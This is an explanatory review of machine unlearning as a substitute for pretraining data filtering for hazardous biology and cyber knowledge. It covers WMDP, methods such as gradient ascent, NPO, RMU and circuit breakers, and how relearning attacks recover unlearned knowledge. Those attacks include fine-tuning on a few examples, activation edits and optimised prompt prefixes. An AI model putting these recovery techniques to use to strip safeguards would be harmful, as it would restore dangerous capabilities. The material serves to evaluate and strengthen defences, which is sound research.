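# Can machine unlearning replace pretraining data filtering in models that are already trained?

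## Unlearning, filtering and what a substitute would have to do

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, its first round of training on text. Some of that text covers dangerous subjects, such as modifying viruses or writing software exploits, and the developer may discover how much of it the model has absorbed only by testing the finished model. Pretraining data filtering removes such text from the corpus before training begins. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses the chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Once a model is trained, the developer can use filtering only by training a new one from scratch. Unlearning avoids that, which makes it the natural way to fix an existing model, provided that the removed knowledge does not return.

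In 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter protections for its model Claude Opus 4. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), it did so because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Training, weights and release

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Pretraining adjusts them so that the model better predicts each next token across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words). Fine-tuning adapts the model to a task or style of answering through a shorter round of training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

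Filtering adds little computation if a developer has yet to train the model, but applying it to an existing model means repeating the whole pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation. One pretraining run took about 15,600 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, or five days on 128 of them, and the compute contract for all the project's pretraining came to $476,000. These models are small by current standards, and the team stopped training them once they had learned enough biology for the experiments.

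What a developer can do about a finished model also depends on how people access it. Users of a hosted model never hold the weights, so the developer can screen requests and answers, watch for misuse, and replace the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can then switch off any filter that comes with the model, fine-tune it as they like, and pass copies on. They compare two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update of the hosted model GPT-4o turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done so with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper appeared. Unlearning has the same limit, because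 a developer can use it to clean the version it distributes from now on but not the copies people already have.

### A privacy goal and a capability goal

Researchers worked on unlearning to protect personal data before they applied it to dangerous knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the growth in interest from about 2016 to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Many machine-learning researchers took this right to cover models trained on the data as well. Deleting a whole model at one person's request would be extreme, and retraining it for each request would cost too much, so they looked for a way to remove one person's records from the weights.

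Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues state that goal exactly in *From Dormant to Deleted*. Let D be the training data, F the forget set (the records to remove) and R the retain set (here, everything else in D). Let A be the training procedure, so the developer's model is A(D). An unlearning algorithm takes A(D), R and F and returns a new model M. Ideally, M matches A(R), the model the same procedure would have produced without F. The only drawback of A(R) is the compute needed to train it, and approximate unlearning tries to come close to A(R) with less.

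Unlearning hazardous knowledge aims to remove a capability, which changes the role of the forget set. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes forget and retain sets in this setting as curated collections that illustrate what the model should lose and keep. They need not come from the original training data. A few thousand virology papers, for example, represent a whole field, and the method has to generalise from them to facts they do not contain.

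Siddiqui and colleagues regard this as an inherently less well specified problem, for good reasons. No clear line separates forbidden biology from permissible biology, and nobody can identify every training document that contributed to a skill. A model can also infer things that were not in any training document, so a correct answer after unlearning does not always mean that the unlearning failed. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) make this last point most strongly in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, arguing that a model may rebuild a removed capability from harmless knowledge that it should retain.

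When the goal is to remove a capability, unlearning is usually judged against an oracle model, which Lee and colleagues define as a model trained on the same pretraining data with all content directly related to the unwanted capability perfectly filtered out. The oracle is the ideal result of filtering, so whether unlearning can replace filtering depends on how closely an unlearned model resembles it. Nobody has an oracle for a commercial model, so experimenters either build small ones or use an imperfectly filtered model instead. Even a true oracle is not guaranteed to be harmless. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, and the model might still draw something very like him. Filtering therefore shares unlearning's problem that a model may infer what was removed from what remains.

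Resemblance can also be superficial, because an unlearned model may only suppress knowledge that its weights still hold. From the outside, it can look identical to a model whose weights no longer hold that knowledge. Lee and colleagues showed this with a small model trained on English and Korean text and an oracle trained only on the English. They tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost perfectly in both languages. When they then fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle learned it, because most of its old ability was still easy to recover.

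### WMDP and its weaknesses

A public test of weapon-making knowledge would itself be dangerous, so experiments on dangerous knowledge commonly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Academics and technical consultants wrote its four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of truly hazardous knowledge, and experts flagged sensitive items for removal. The paper reports 4,157 questions, but the version in use now is smaller, with 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to the unlearning paper *ICCU* (2026).

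WMDP is a proxy for hazardous knowledge. According to the WMDP paper, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but a high score does not make a model dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The paper checks the proxy against 122 biology questions judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is useful evidence that the public set is a fair sample of written knowledge, but it does not cover laboratory skill or the ability to interpret images and use software tools, which O'Brien and colleagues note a real attempt may also demand.

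The benchmark's multiple-choice format is a less obvious weakness. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. When they showed three language models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain this for at least one of the models, because its reported knowledge cutoff was December 2023, before the benchmark came out. All three models answered the same 405 questions correctly this way, nearly a third of the biology part. The team calls the remaining 868 questions the robust subset. Removing the 405 probably discards some sound questions too, because a model that knows virology can sometimes recognise the one true statement among four.

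The effect on results is large. The table gives the accuracy of three models from that study that differ in their training data.

| Model | All biology questions | The 405 guessable questions | The 868 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Stricter filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Looser filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Much of the filtered models' score on the full set comes from guesswork, which makes them seem to know more of the subject than they do. Even on the robust subset, they score well above the 25% expected by chance. O'Brien and colleagues therefore added a cloze (fill-the-gap) test, in which the model sees the question but no list of options. They measure how probable the model finds each candidate answer, correct for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. Since the model cannot compare the options, it cannot gain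 by picking the odd one out or the longest. They dropped questions that make no sense without the list, such as those with "all of the above", which left 1,076. On this test, the filtered models scored at about chance.

The unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with the benchmark cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with seven billion weights, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected by chance. A model that was ignorant of the subject but still as good at spotting the likely option should score closer to 40%. The lower score suggests that the method disrupts how the model handles any text on the topic, beyond removing whatever facts it removes. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different models, but O'Brien and colleagues saw a similar pattern within one family of models. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's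 internal processing of harmful text, gave somewhat lower multiple-choice scores than filtering, while filtering gave somewhat lower scores on the cloze version.

### What a substitute has to pass

Barez and colleagues list five criteria for judging an unlearning method: whether its effect extends to other wordings of the material, whether the model keeps its other abilities, how much time and computation the method takes, how well it resists adversarial attacks, and how well it resists relearning. With some adjustment, these criteria can also be used to judge unlearning as a replacement for filtering.

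The model must do badly on direct questions about the target subject. For biology, this means questions from the full WMDP set and its robust and cloze versions, and the sensible target is the oracle's score. Scoring below the oracle is no better than matching it, for the reason just given.

A substitute for filtering must do little damage to the model's other abilities. The standard check is MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, but an average over so many subjects can hide damage to those close to the unlearned material. After the unlearning by Li and colleagues, Zephyr-7B's MMLU score dropped only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores in virology and computer security fell steeply. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method removed introductory knowledge in both subjects. O'Brien and colleagues address this problem by reporting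 school and college biology separately from the 53 subjects unrelated to biology. Another method that Li and colleagues tried lowered the biology score by six points but the MMLU score by thirteen, and reduced the model's rating for conversation from 7.33 to 1.00.

A substitute would also have to resist prompts that try to recover the unlearned knowledge. A user who cannot change the weights can still rephrase a question, write in another language, put worked examples before the question, or use a jailbreak, an input designed to get around a model's safeguards. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described the ideal as unlearning that holds against extraction attempts, unfamiliar situations and small amounts of fine-tuning, and added that methods often fell short.

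Fine-tuning is the hardest test and the one on which the comparison with filtering chiefly turns. A relearning attack fine-tunes the unlearned model to bring the knowledge back. Some recovery is inevitable, because any model can learn virology from virology papers, an oracle included. Siddiqui and colleagues turn this into a definition of tamper resistance. Suppose an attacker has the retain set R and a small part S of the forget set, and uses them to fine-tune both the unlearned model M and the retrained model A(R). Then M is tamper-resistant if

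accuracy of the fine-tuned M on the rest of F ≤ accuracy of the fine-tuned A(R) on the rest of F.

Whatever M gains beyond A(R) must have been in its weights all along.

Such a comparison means little without an attack budget, which is the steps, tokens or computing time the attacker uses. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase the effort required. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers, more than any earlier study they compare themselves with. That took about 17 hours on two processors, a fraction of 1% of the pretraining effort. They grant that this is not much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect good data to be scarcer than computing power, given that Li and colleagues spent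 over $200,000 on WMDP, a harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge.

Experimenters also differ in how they summarise several attacks. Lee and colleagues run attacks at different learning rates and report the highest recovery at each point, while O'Brien and colleagues average four runs. An attacker keeps the best run, so the maximum is the fairer figure. The same test should include benign fine-tuning on unrelated text, since ordinary customers do this without meaning to restore anything.

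Finally, the substitute has to cost much less than retraining. Lee and colleagues argue that filtering is also expensive because someone must label the entire pretraining corpus, and they call precise filtering at that scale impractical. The experience of O'Brien and colleagues suggests otherwise, at least for biology. Their keyword list cleared nine in ten documents, and a small classifier handled the rest. If that holds for larger corpora, nearly all the saving from unlearning comes from avoiding the pretraining run, and any extra training a method needs to withstand fine-tuning reduces that saving.

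## How unlearning changes a trained model

Most unlearning methods are short fine-tuning runs with an unusual objective. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, give the general form:

L = α_f × L_forget + α_r × L_retain

Training minimizes the loss L. The forget term L_forget decreases as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain term L_retain decreases as the model does better on the retain set or stays closer to its old behaviour there. The coefficients α_f and α_r weight the two terms. Families of methods differ mainly in the forget term, which largely determines how much unlearning damages the rest of the model.

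### Pushing the probability down

Ordinary training minimises −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the text it should predict. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set. It minimises

L_GA = average over the forget set of log p(y | x)

where x is a prompt and y is the continuation that the model should lose. The reasoning is that training lowered the prediction loss on this text, so raising it again should undo the training. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey, reject this. Gradient ascent starts a new path from the finished model instead of retracing the old one, and it leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

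Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the prediction loss has no upper limit. As the probability the model gives the next token falls from 0.5 to 0.05 to 0.0005, the loss climbs from 0.7 to 3.0 to 7.6. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show with a simple classifier that each step keeps moving the model by about the same amount even after it has stopped predicting the text. They call the result catastrophic collapse: the model briefly comes closer to one that never saw the data, then loses its general abilities and produces gibberish.

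Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set:

L = −(prediction loss on the forget set) + (prediction loss on the retain set)

The retain term limits how much the model changes, but the gradient ascent term is still unbounded. When Zhang and colleagues removed 1% of their test data, gradient ascent with a retain term reached its best result at the sixth update and then declined drastically. A developer would have to stop at the right moment, and Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that predicts when that is.

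Their own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a technique for training models on human preferences. The original technique uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats the forget set as rejected answers and does without the preferred ones:

L_NPO = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

Here p_ref is the probability that the original model gave the same text, and β is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied, for each example, by

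W = 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β)

With β = 1, W equals 1 at the start, when p = p_ref. It drops to 0.2 when the text has become nine times less likely, and to about 0.02 when it has become a hundred times less likely. NPO's updates therefore shrink on text that the model has already unlearned. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

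Negative preference optimization (NPO) was tested on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors do not exist, experimenters can fine-tune one model on all of them and another on only some, then compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the forgotten authors. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only NPO variants produced answers that a statistical test could not distinguish from the retrained model's. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term did so while largely preserving the model's other abilities, and with tuned coefficients it worked even at 90%. These results are good evidence that the method is stable, but weaker evidence that it would remove hazardous knowledge, since facts learned in five passes of fine-tuning are probably easier to remove than biology learned throughout pretraining.

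### Training toward a uniform output

MaxEnt, short for maximising entropy, gives the model a fixed target on forget-set text: every token in its vocabulary should be equally likely to come next. Lee and colleagues write the objective as

L = L_uniform + L_retain

where L_uniform is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the model's output and the uniform distribution. L_retain is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. Unlike gradient ascent, this forget term has a minimum, which the model reaches when its output carries no information.

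Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, object that plain entropy maximisation still disturbs the weights for tokens that the model has already lost, and that retained knowledge shares those weights. They clamp the loss:

L_forget = average over tokens of max(0, τ × log V − H)

V is the size of the vocabulary, H is the entropy of the model's output at that token (its uncertainty, at most log V), and τ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Once H reaches τ × log V, the token stops contributing to the update.

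A model that had never read any virology would still write fluent sentences about viruses, many of them wrong, so a uniform output is far from what an oracle model would produce. Zhang and colleagues consider fluent but incorrect answers the better target for imitating a retrained model. In their experiments, models trained to answer "I don't know" also gave that answer to commonsense questions.

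### RMU: scrambling the activations

The methods described so far act on the model's output, but Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark, acts on its internal activations. After each of a language model's layers, every token has an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that the next layer takes as input. RMU corrupts the activations of hazardous text at one fairly early layer, which makes them hard for later layers to process.

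The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and draws a random vector u of length 1, which stays fixed throughout. The two terms are

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens of ‖M(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens of ‖M₀(t) − M(t)‖²

and the full loss is L_forget + α × L_retain. M(t) is the activation of token t at the chosen layer, ℓ, in the model under training, and M₀(t) is its activation in the frozen copy. The double bars denote distance, and c sets how long the target vector is. Li and colleagues compute the loss only at layer ℓ and update the weights only in layers ℓ−2, ℓ−1 and ℓ, which saves memory on large models.

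Bau Lab's *AI Safety*, a university course page, uses c = 6.5 and α = 1200 in its sample code. If activations had three numbers instead of thousands, and u were (0.6, 0, 0.8), the target c·u would be (3.9, 0, 5.2).

One token in a virology passage from the forget set has the activation (1, 2, 0). Its squared distance from the target is about 39.5, and the update changes the three layers so that the token lands closer to the target next time. A passage from an encyclopaedia article on railways, taken from the retain set, goes through both copies of the model. The copies are identical at the first update, so the retain term is zero and only the virology passage affects the weights. But the same weights process the railway passage, so its activations can change too. If one of its tokens drifts by 0.1 in each of its three numbers, the squared distance is only 0.03, but the retain term multiplies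 this by 1200 to give 36, nearly as much as the virology token contributed. From the second update on, the retain term moves the railway activations back toward their original values while the forget term keeps moving the virology activations toward the target.

In Yi-34B, a model with 34 billion weights, activations on forget-set text grew sharply after around 200 updates, while activations on ordinary biology and computing text stayed close to their original size. An earlier version of the method steered activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's. Li and colleagues dropped this when they found the benefit came from the size of the activations, not their direction.

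According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), RMU is highly sensitive to keywords, and a hazardous concept in a prompt distorts the model's internal representations of all the tokens after it. Later variants change the target. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes one of them, Adaptive RMU, which scales the random vector to the size of each token's original activation instead of using one constant c for all text.

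### Circuit breaking with low-rank adapters

Circuit breaking also changes activations, but its reference point is the model's own earlier behaviour. The method comes from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), and its original aim was to stop harmful responses of many kinds, not to erase a subject. Training turns the activation of harmful text until it lies at right angles to the activation that the original model would have produced. With h for the new activation and h₀ for the original one, the loss is

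L = a × max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful text + b × ‖h − h₀‖ on retain text

The cosine is 1 when the two activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, where the loss stops pushing them apart. The coefficient a starts high and falls during training while b rises, so training first disrupts the model and later repairs it. The loss does not control the length of the activations, and they often grow much longer, as they do under RMU.

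Developers usually apply circuit breaking through low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Instead of editing a weight matrix W₀ directly, they freeze it and train a small addition:

W = W₀ + s × B × A

B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small, and s is a scaling constant. At rank 16, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues train only about 0.2% as many weights as a seven-billion-weight model contains. The low rank limits how far the model can drift. Switching off the adapter restores the original model, which is convenient for a hosted service, but a developer who publishes weights would have to merge the adapter into them first.

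*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) trains rank-16 adapters on the linear layers from 0 to 20, comparing activations at layers 10 and 20, for 500 steps on batches of 16. Training had to run longer than the original work had claimed. The retain set in the original experiments included examples of the model refusing requests. Leaving these out made the model more robust but less capable.

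### What the developer needs, and what it costs

All these methods need the weights, a forget set and usually a retain set. Li and colleagues' forget set for biology was the PubMed papers that experts had used to write the WMDP questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub by keyword, had another language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for offensive detail, and kept those rated 9 or higher. RMU never trains on the questions themselves, but it does train on the papers behind the biology questions, so a low score on those questions is better evidence that the method removes what the forget set covers than that it generalises to the rest of the field.

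The WMDP Benchmark reports that RMU worked better when the retain text had little in common with the forget text, because training on related material tended to bring back what the forget term was removing. The experiments therefore used Wikitext, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the retain sets of ordinary biology and computing text that had been built for the paper.

Unlearning takes far less computation than pretraining. Forgetting 10% of TOFU means processing 400 question-and-answer pairs ten times in batches of 32, or about 125 updates, which Zhang and colleagues ran on two graphics processors. At the pace of the fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues, a 500-step circuit-breaking run would take about 1/9,000 of the processor time of one of their pretraining runs. This estimate is rough because batch sizes differ, but even if it were ten times too low, the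 fraction would be only about 1/900. Lee and colleagues note that standard methods also need labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) describes RMU as computationally expensive, but the alternative it proposes adjusts selected internal features while the model runs.

### Scores before any attack

The table gives the original RMU results, which Li and colleagues reported in 2024. It shows the accuracy of three models on biology and cybersecurity before and after unlearning. Chance accuracy is 25% throughout.

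| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7% → 31.2% | 75.3% → 30.7% | 74.8% → 34.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% → 28.2% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 68.2% → 67.1% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |
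| MMLU computer security | 65.0% → 45.0% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 80.0% → 58.0% |

The paper's first edition gave slightly different figures for Zephyr-7B, probably because Li and colleagues later revised both the question set and the method.

Like Zephyr-7B, the two larger models fell to near chance on WMDP and lost one or two points on MMLU. The older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, left biology accuracy at 43.8% and cut MMLU to 51.2%. LLMU, which ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation, is built on gradient ascent. Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn chemistry, and Zephyr-7B's accuracy on it stayed at 45.8%, so the damage did not spread to every technical subject.

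The loss of knowledge did spread to the subjects nearest the target. Two of the three models fell to about chance on introductory virology, and Yi-34B lost 38 points on computer security, a subject in which defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. Scores in college biology, which is further from the target, fell by one to five points. Part of the reason is that Wikitext contains little that would teach the model to distinguish virology from weapons work, so RMU has no basis for separating them. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) offers another explanation, that RMU perturbs activations without regard to which internal features carry the unwanted knowledge.

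In 2025, Lee and colleagues compared methods for removing multiplication and division from a small model while keeping addition and subtraction. After MaxEnt, the model scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. After RMU, it scored 62% and 6.8%. RMU's advantage on WMDP therefore does not hold for every task, although both methods reduced accuracy on the unlearned operations to single digits.

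The 2026 experiments by Dang and colleagues use a close relative of RMU that adds a scaled random vector to the original activation. On the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 25.6% for Zephyr-7B and from 55.7% to 25.5% for Mistral-7B. MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 points for Zephyr-7B and by 6 for Mistral-7B. Unlearning now routinely reduces WMDP accuracy to about chance, but some general knowledge is still lost. Dang and colleagues were not trying to minimise this loss, so their results don't show how small current methods can make it.

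Their main finding is that unlearning can change a model's behaviour on matters far from the forget set, which a developer who checks only WMDP and MMLU scores would miss. They replaced the random vector with one that represents a concept inside the model, such as positive sentiment. Zephyr-7B then scored 26.5% on WMDP and 54.8% on MMLU, almost the same as with the random vector. But it correctly labelled only 43.9% of negative sentences as negative, compared with 77.1% with the random vector and 82.5% before unlearning.

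Repeated unlearning can also damage a model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues applied several methods four times in succession to a model that had memorised BBC news articles, as a developer with a stream of removal requests would. Their own method stayed stable, while the strongest competitor collapsed. The method's inventors ran these tests themselves, but the concern is general because each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have already altered.

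### What a score at chance can establish

A WMDP score near 25% is good evidence that the unlearned model won't reliably answer plain questions. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right answer out of the unlearned model's activations, but these did only slightly better than chance at any layer. They then ran an automated search for a string of characters that would make Yi-34B answer one biology and one cybersecurity prompt. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps but failed on the unlearned one after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one processor. A page announcing the first version of the method claimed that unlearning removes hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether".

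A failed probe does not show that RMU has removed knowledge from a model's weights. RMU adds noise to the activations that the probe reads, so the probe will fail whether or not the weights still contain the facts. RMU also leaves the weights after layer ℓ, the last layer it edits, unchanged, so those later layers still store whatever knowledge they stored before. Li and colleagues, who introduced RMU, acknowledge that it may hide knowledge more than it unlearns it because it edits only three layers.

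An unlearned model can also score better than it should. On TOFU with 1% of the authors to forget, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report a combined score (higher is better) of 0.655 for a model retrained without those authors and at least 0.800 for their unlearned model. The retrained model scores lower because it still makes plausible guesses about authors missing from its training data, and the scoring rule penalises any overlap with the true answers. An unlearned model that scores higher than the retrained one has learned to avoid the answers, so it doesn't behave like a model that was never trained on them.

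Shankar and colleagues separate three depths of unlearning: the model stops expressing the knowledge under ordinary prompts, its internal traces of the knowledge weaken, or it becomes equivalent to a model retrained without the forget set. They conclude that benchmarks such as WMDP and TOFU detect the shallowest depth well but cannot certify the deepest. They consider the deepest the minimum defence for hazardous knowledge, and none of the methods they reviewed achieves it. Li and colleagues found an early sign of this shortfall in 2024, when an unlearned Mistral-7B regained its performance after they fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set.

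## How unlearned knowledge is recovered

Fine-tuning on the forget set restored the score of Li and colleagues' unlearned Mistral-7B. It may have exposed knowledge that the weights still held, or it may have taught the subject again. Later experiments distinguish these possibilities by restricting the attacker to a handful of examples, text that leaves out the answers, text on other subjects, or methods that involve no training.

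According to Shankar and colleagues, most published tests of unlearning assume an attacker who can only send prompts. Users of an open-weight model can do far more, including altering its activations while it runs, and some developers of hosted models sell fine-tuning.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Jakub Łucki and colleagues made the widest comparison of attacks, testing them on three protected versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the public RMU model. They trained the second with NPO plus a retain term, and the third to refuse hazardous questions using direct preference optimization (DPO), the preference-training technique that NPO adapts. The DPO model represented ordinary safety training, which is not expected to remove knowledge. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4% and guessing scores 25%.

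| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Reading intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Optimised text before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

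Before any attack, the NPO and DPO models had lost six and eight points on MMLU, while the RMU model had lost one. Some of the NPO and DPO models' resistance may therefore come from general damage. The team concentrated on biology because unlearning had lowered the cybersecurity scores much less, which made it hard to measure recovery in cybersecurity.

### Fine-tuning on part of the forget set

Five forget-set examples brought the RMU model within two points of the original. Five examples cannot contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. NPO resisted this small attack better than RMU, but not a somewhat larger one. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), the same base model had a forgetting score of 0.74 after NPO unlearning on biology (higher means better forgotten). Three passes of relearning lowered the score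 to 0.49, and an attack with 60 forget-set examples lowered it to 0.37. If the score is one minus accuracy, as its starting value suggests, the 60 examples raised accuracy from about 26% to 63%.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) show in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* that fine-tuning can recover unlearned knowledge even when the fine-tuning data omits the answers. They used gradient ascent to make Phi-1.5, a small language model, forget ten of the invented authors in TOFU. For each author, they fine-tuned the unlearned model on question-and-answer pairs that never mention one chosen book, then asked for that book's title. This recovered the title more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light. In a similar test on a Llama-2 model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books, fine-tuning on passages that contain neither "Hermione" nor "Granger" led the model to name Hermione Granger again.

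These attacks were less successful after longer unlearning and, on TOFU, when relearning ran for more than 40 steps. A developer could therefore gain some protection by unlearning for longer, but with gradient ascent this soon destroys the model's general abilities.

Attackers with more data do even better. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tests several well-known unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attacker fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 WMDP biology questions and tested it on 255 others, of which the original model had answered 51.0% correctly. Training continued until accuracy passed 60% or the model's general language ability deteriorated badly. Some methods slowed relearning when each update was small, but none prevented it once the attacker had tried a wide enough range of update sizes. Since 60% is nine points above the original score,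 the attack could have taught the model new knowledge as well as recovered what it had unlearned. The results are therefore good evidence that the methods offer little protection, but they only weakly indicate how much knowledge the weights had kept.

### Telling recovery from fresh teaching

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed an attack that measures what information remains in the weights but cannot teach the model the facts it tests. They use facts that are independent of one another, so knowing some of them does not help in guessing the rest. One set covers the years in which major 20th-century events happened.

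The developer unlearns all 785 facts. The attacker then fine-tunes the unlearned model on 628 of them and tests it on the other 157. Learning the date of one treaty does not reveal the date of an unrelated earthquake, so if accuracy on the 157 rises, the information must have come from the weights. The attack works because the unlearning covered both groups of facts. If it merely taught the model to withhold answers of this kind, training the model to give 628 of them should also lead it to give the others.

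Deeb and Roger define full removal as

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer to a question, θ is the weights after the original training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that date, its weights after full unlearning should not differ in any predictable way from those left after fully unlearning 1948.

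They tested Llama 3 8B after gradient difference, RMU, and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. They tuned each to cost no more than 5% of the model's accuracy on the retain set. Their measure is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions can slightly improve any model's test-taking, so the original model received the same training as a control. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. If the original model scored 80% after this training, an unlearned one would score at least 70%. The rate slightly overstates recovery, because a model that knew nothing would still guess 25% of the answers correctly and so have a recovery rate of 31% in this example. Most of the lost accuracy still came back.

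Letting unlearning damage the model's other abilities more did not prevent recovery. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, yet accuracy on the unlearned facts was still high after the attack.

Two further experiments support the design. In the first, the attack reached at most 31.2% accuracy on invented names and birth years that the model had never seen, so the fine-tuning taught it almost nothing about people left out of the fine-tuning. The second used a model that certainly contained the knowledge. Training only the first half of its layers taught it invented birthdays, which it recalled with 98% accuracy. Some of these were then unlearned by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack raised it back to 83%.

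The one clear exception was a model that had learned the same invented birthdays through fine-tuning. Gradient difference and the wrong-answer method left recovery rates below 35%, though RMU's stayed high. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a recovery rate below 35% means an accuracy below 35%, barely above the 31.2% of the model that had never seen the data. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes, which are easier to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but the result supports the earlier doubt about whether success on TOFU carries over to knowledge from pretraining.

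If the attack fails, the knowledge may still be in the model. An unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering 628 of them would do little to recover the rest. The test also requires facts that are independent of each other, so it cannot cover a skill such as programming. Deeb and Roger had to cut down WMDP because some of its questions test skills and others depend on the same piece of information.

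### Fine-tuning on related public text

An attacker who has none of the forget set can use public writing on the same subject. Hu and colleagues tested this on WMDP biology and cybersecurity. They chose 15 questions, found public articles related to each, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background from them. They checked that none of this text directly answered a test question. They tested with 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 10.

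The table shows the average grades for Zephyr-7B when the developer applied unlearning through low-rank adapters. The original model's grade was 5.92.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning on public text |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 1.09 | 5.20 |
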